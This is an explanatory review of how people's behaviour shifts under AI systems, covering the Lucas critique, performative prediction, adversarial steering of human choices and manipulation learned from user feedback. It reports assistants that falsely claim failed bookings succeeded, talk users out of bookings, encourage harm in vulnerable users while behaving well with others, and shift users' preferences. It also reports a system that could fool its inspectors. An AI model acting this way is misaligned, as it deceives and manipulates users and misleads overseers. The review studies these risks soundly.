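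Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated responses fitted to real data, on recorded decisions by radiologists and on house prices, where it did as well as or better than the rival methods they tried. The method needs enough records of how people responded to each display under consideration. To evaluate a display nobody has seen yet, a designer still needs a theory of how people will respond to it.

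## When people change in response to the system

A designer usually fits a choice model to behaviour recorded before the system, or at least its latest version, existed. Once people start using the system, their behaviour can come to differ from those records in three ways.

People learn how the system works. Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggerated confidence display helped people who used it briefly and without feedback. Someone who used it every day might eventually notice that advice marked 80 per cent is right only about 60 per cent of the time, and start to discount it. A model fitted to new users would then overestimate how much the advice changes that person's answers.

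People also change their behaviour to get what they want from a system. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. If having many open credit lines counts against applicants, some will close a few before applying. This makes them no more likely to repay, so the number of credit lines becomes less useful for predicting default.

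Finally, the system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than constantly encouraging good habits, so Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content.

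Refitting the model to new data would correct for the daily user's discounting. At the bank, refitting would lead applicants to change their behaviour again in response to the new model. The refitted model might predict Alice's orders very well, but its accuracy would hide the fact that she once wanted something else.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in models of whole economies. Governments used large statistical models, fitted to past data, to compare policies that they had never tried. In simplified form, such a model is

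next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for numbers estimated from the data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed the policy in the formula and kept θ fixed. The economist Robert Lucas objected to this in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. The numbers in θ summarise how households and firms make decisions, and their decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes θ as well.

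One of his examples is consumer spending. In a theory by Milton Friedman, people spend a fixed share k of what they regard as their permanent income and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who sees only total income will find that an extra dollar raises spending by

k × V_permanent / (V_permanent + V_temporary)

where each V is the variance of that part of income. If k is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the estimate is 45 cents. Suppose the government now cuts taxes by $100 a month. The fitted model predicts $45 of extra spending in the first month. But people who believe that the cut is permanent will spend $90, and people who know that it will last only one month will spend just a few dollars of it straight away. The estimate was right for the old mixture of income changes and is wrong for both kinds of tax cut.

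Lucas accepted that these models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept refitting them and correcting for recent errors, so a slow drift in people's decision rules had little effect on the forecasts. He argued that this success doesn't show how accurate the models would be under a new policy. For the designer of a machine, the policy is the machine's behaviour. A driver model that engineers refit every night might predict the next day's traffic very well and still be wrong about what drivers would do if self-driving cars began to merge more assertively.

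It may be safer to change an AI system's behaviour in small steps. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that the critique limits its own method, but cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy. The argument is weaker for a product people use many times a day, and many small steps in the same direction add up to a large change.

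Another response is to simulate people who adapt. *ADAGE* (2025) proposes simulations in which people and policy adjust to each other. *General Social Agents* (2025) argues that language models are less exposed to the critique than simulated people with fixed rules, because they can interpret a new policy and reason about how to respond. Its method uses theory to choose prompts and checks them on related human data. In two applications, this substantially reduced prediction error in new experiments with people. The method still relies on behavioural relationships that stay the same between the old settings and the new one. Language models can also miss how people adjust to a changed situation, as several did in Hou's small Horizon test.

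### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ now stand for the parameters of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the model is in use. If the designer keeps retraining the model on the latest data, then

θ_{t+1} = argmin (average loss of θ on data from D(θ_t)), over all θ

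where argmin means the θ that gives the lowest value.

Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a road. The longer the predicted delay, the more drivers avoid the road, so the actual delay averages 30 − 0.5θ minutes when the app predicts θ. Before the app existed, the average was 30 minutes, so the app first predicts 30. Drivers stay away, and the delay averages 15 minutes. After retraining, the app predicts 15, drivers return, and the delay rises to 22.5. The next predictions are 22.5, 18.75 and 20.6, and they settle at 20, where the prediction matches the average delay. A model that retraining would leave unchanged is called performatively stable.

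Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model. Its smoothness, β, limits how fast its slope can change with the data or the parameters. With a sharply curved loss, a small shift in the data moves the best model only slightly. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

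For squared error in the navigation example, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance between the prediction and the stable value. The first prediction is 10 minutes above the stable value, and after four rounds of retraining the prediction is within a minute of it.

If drivers reacted more strongly, so that the delay was 44 − 1.2θ, a prediction of 20 would still come true. But an app that started at 22 would next predict 17.6, 22.9 and 16.5, with larger swings each time. Sometimes no prediction is stable, for example if the road is clear whenever the app predicts a jam and jammed whenever it doesn't. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a version of retraining that penalises large jumps between one model and the next. If the app moved only halfway to each newly fitted value, its distance from 20 would shrink by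 nine tenths each time, even with these drivers. The review also warns that stabilising methods can increase bias, and describes variants that protect underrepresented groups.

The condition is hard to check because a designer rarely knows ε before releasing the system. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is false if drivers trust the app less after a few wrong predictions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, notes that performative prediction assumes only that the data shift smoothly, whereas other theories of strategic behaviour start from what people are trying to achieve. The result therefore applies widely, but a designer cannot use the theory alone to determine whether people are better off.

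### Stable but bad for people

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a stable model and the most accurate one. The numbers in their example could also describe a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. If the bank predicted a 50 per cent risk of default for everyone, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would default. A higher predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50 adds 0.3 points to the actual risk, and each point below 50 subtracts 0.3.

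| Bank's model | Predicted risk in group A | Actual risk in group A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Lowest possible error | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Retraining leads to the stable model, which gives the bank no reason to change anything. The model's predictions are exactly right, but partly because the interest rates based on them add 4.3 percentage points to group A's risk. The model with the lowest error exaggerates that risk, which pushes the two groups further apart and makes both easier to predict. A bank that understood its influence and cared only about accuracy would therefore cause more defaults in group A than a bank that kept retraining.

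If people respond only a little and the loss is sharply curved, stable models and lowest-error models are close together. Outside those conditions, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can be arbitrarily poor and that retraining can converge to the model with the highest error. Suppose the two groups start out identical and each point of predicted risk shifts the actual risk by 0.8 points. Retraining leads the bank to predict 50 per cent for everyone, with an error of 0.25. If it predicted 100 per cent for group A and 0 for group B, 90 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B would default, and the error would fall to 0.10. Group A's borrowers would be much better off with the less accurate model, since 50 per cent of them would default instead of 90 per cent.

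Neither stability nor accuracy measures what happens to borrowers, so a designer who cares about borrowers has to measure their outcomes separately, for example by counting defaults that lower interest rates would have prevented.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

In the bank example, harm is a side effect of prediction. A designer can also use a choice model to push people towards a result the designer wants. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how well this works. They trained a neural network to imitate people's recorded choices in simple tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to steer the network's choices. Finally, they let the second program set the conditions for new participants recruited online.

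| Task | What the program aimed for | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choose repeatedly between two squares that carry equally many rewards | A preference for one square | People chose it 70% of the time |
| Press a key for one symbol but not for another | As many mistakes as possible | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner, played by the program | The highest earnings for the program | It earned more than a partner that acted at random |
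| The same investment game | Equal earnings | The gap was smaller than with a random partner |

In the first task, each square carried 25 rewards, so an inspector who only counted them would have found nothing wrong. People without a preference would have chosen each square half the time, although the experiment had no control group to confirm this.

Steering worked better with a more accurate choice model. The program that practised on the network trained with human choices steered that network towards the target 76 per cent of the time, while a program that practised on a standard learning algorithm managed only 58 per cent against the same network. Participants earned only a cent per reward and each did just one short task, so the results don't show how far anyone could steer a decision about a job or a mortgage. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that the network's predictions may fail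 when the program creates situations unlike those in the recordings.

The last two rows of the table are for the same network and differ only in the goal of the second program. This suggests that a designer can't judge whether a choice model is dangerous without knowing what the system will use it for.

### Assistants trained for approval

An assistant may learn to manipulate people even if nobody chooses that goal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users, which were also language models. The researchers made these users approve of some replies that were bad for them. The conversations were about personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky behaviour, or politics.

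Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the models had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the assistant learned to claim it had made the booking.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users vulnerable. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such behaviour can easily be missed in an average over all users. If an assistant gave harmful replies in 90 per cent of its conversations with vulnerable users, those would make up 1.8 per cent of all conversations, and a tester who read 50 at random would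 have a 40 per cent chance of seeing no harmful replies. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests, which could give a company false confidence. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

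The main weakness of the evidence is that no real people took part and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies. They point out that even a few people who reward such replies are enough for the result to matter, and they cite a separate study with human raters that found similar effects at lower stakes. The experiment does not show how often this would happen in a real product.

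A more realistic simulator would leave fewer errors for training to exploit, but it might not solve this problem. If some real users reward flattery or can't check what the assistant has done, a perfect simulator would reproduce these weaknesses, and training would exploit them.

### What counts as help when wants can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning so that the reward can change. In their model, a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they score each event. The machine's actions can change this state as well as the outside world.

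In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores seeing one at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0, while showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, as he scores it at each moment, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No plan is best by the standards of both the present Bob, who would never want this, and the converted Bob, who always would.

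Planning less far ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob but creates others. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead can take into account that clickbait makes people lose trust in its recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
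|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Cannot aim for improvement beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on it allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
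| The person's at this moment, ignoring the future | Still allows clickbait |
| That of one version of the person, picked by the designer | The designer has to decide which version is right |
| That of every possible version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

Systems that maximise clicks over time are closest to the first row, and systems trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closest to the second. A system that counts only a person's initial wishes can still influence that person. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

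No row is satisfactory in every case, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that none can be. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of this kind. Some systems, such as a tutor or a therapy program, are also meant to influence the people who use them.

### Whether AI systems should model people at all

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should put more effort into advanced systems that work without models of people. They define human models to include models of what people approve of as well as models of how people think and act. They worry mainly that such models make a system's work harder to check.

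In their example, a system designs a city's transport network, and people inspect the design and pass it if it looks good. Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and all the good ones pass. If the system has learned only about transport, perhaps 10 per cent of its bad designs will pass too, so the probability that a passing design is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. If it has also learned what inspectors like, 60 per cent of its bad designs might pass, and the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63 per cent.

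Kumar and Garrabrant also fear that a programming error would be more dangerous in a system that understands people, because a system needs to know how people respond and what they overlook in order to manipulate them. In a later debate, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, Garrabrant explained that the main danger is that someone inspecting a system may be unable to tell whether it is modelling people or manipulating them, rather than that the system will suddenly switch from one to the other.

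One reply is that a system without a model of people cannot foresee how it will harm them. A 2021 commentary on *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* compares such a system to a robot that everyone trips over. The controllers in Pandya's 2025 thesis need a model of a robot's influence on people for this reason. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of the difficulty themselves. Even a transport network serves people, so a system designing one will probably have to learn something about them.

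Rohin Shah, the other participant in the debate, also objected that avoiding human models would rule out a form of supervision that could make systems much safer. If people supervise how a system reasons, and not only its results, the system will learn about people from their feedback. The experiments by Williams and colleagues give some reason to doubt that such supervision is easy. When their trained models wrote out their reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always presented harmful replies as good for the user. Shah and Garrabrant agreed, however, that some tasks involve more modelling of people than others, and Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

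The choice of whether to use human models has largely been made for today's assistants, because nearly all of them start from language models trained on human text. Kumar and Garrabrant expected systems trained on such text to be more likely to develop human models than systems trained in artificial worlds. Even before Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on people's choices, it predicted them almost as well as specialised theories did. Better human models also have measurable benefits. For example, people showed a modest preference for the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a more realistic simulated user. None of these studies measured whether systems with better human models also deceive people more, so they do not settle the central disagreement.

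Designers can still limit what a system does with its model. One proposal is to penalise changes in what people want:

score = reward − κ × (difference between people's wants with the system and without it)

where κ sets the size of the penalty. The fifth row of Carroll and colleagues' table is the strictest version, in which the difference has to be zero. A fixed penalty may be too weak. Converting Bob gains 800 points over ten steps and 9,800 over a hundred, so a penalty of 1,000 would prevent it in the first case but not in the second. The penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome, such as a student's growing interest in mathematics.

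To calculate the penalty, the designer needs to know what people would have wanted without the system. Predicting this requires another model of people, and the system could learn to exploit that model's errors. A company could instead withhold the system from a randomly chosen group and regularly ask both groups what they want, but this would reveal a change only after it had happened.
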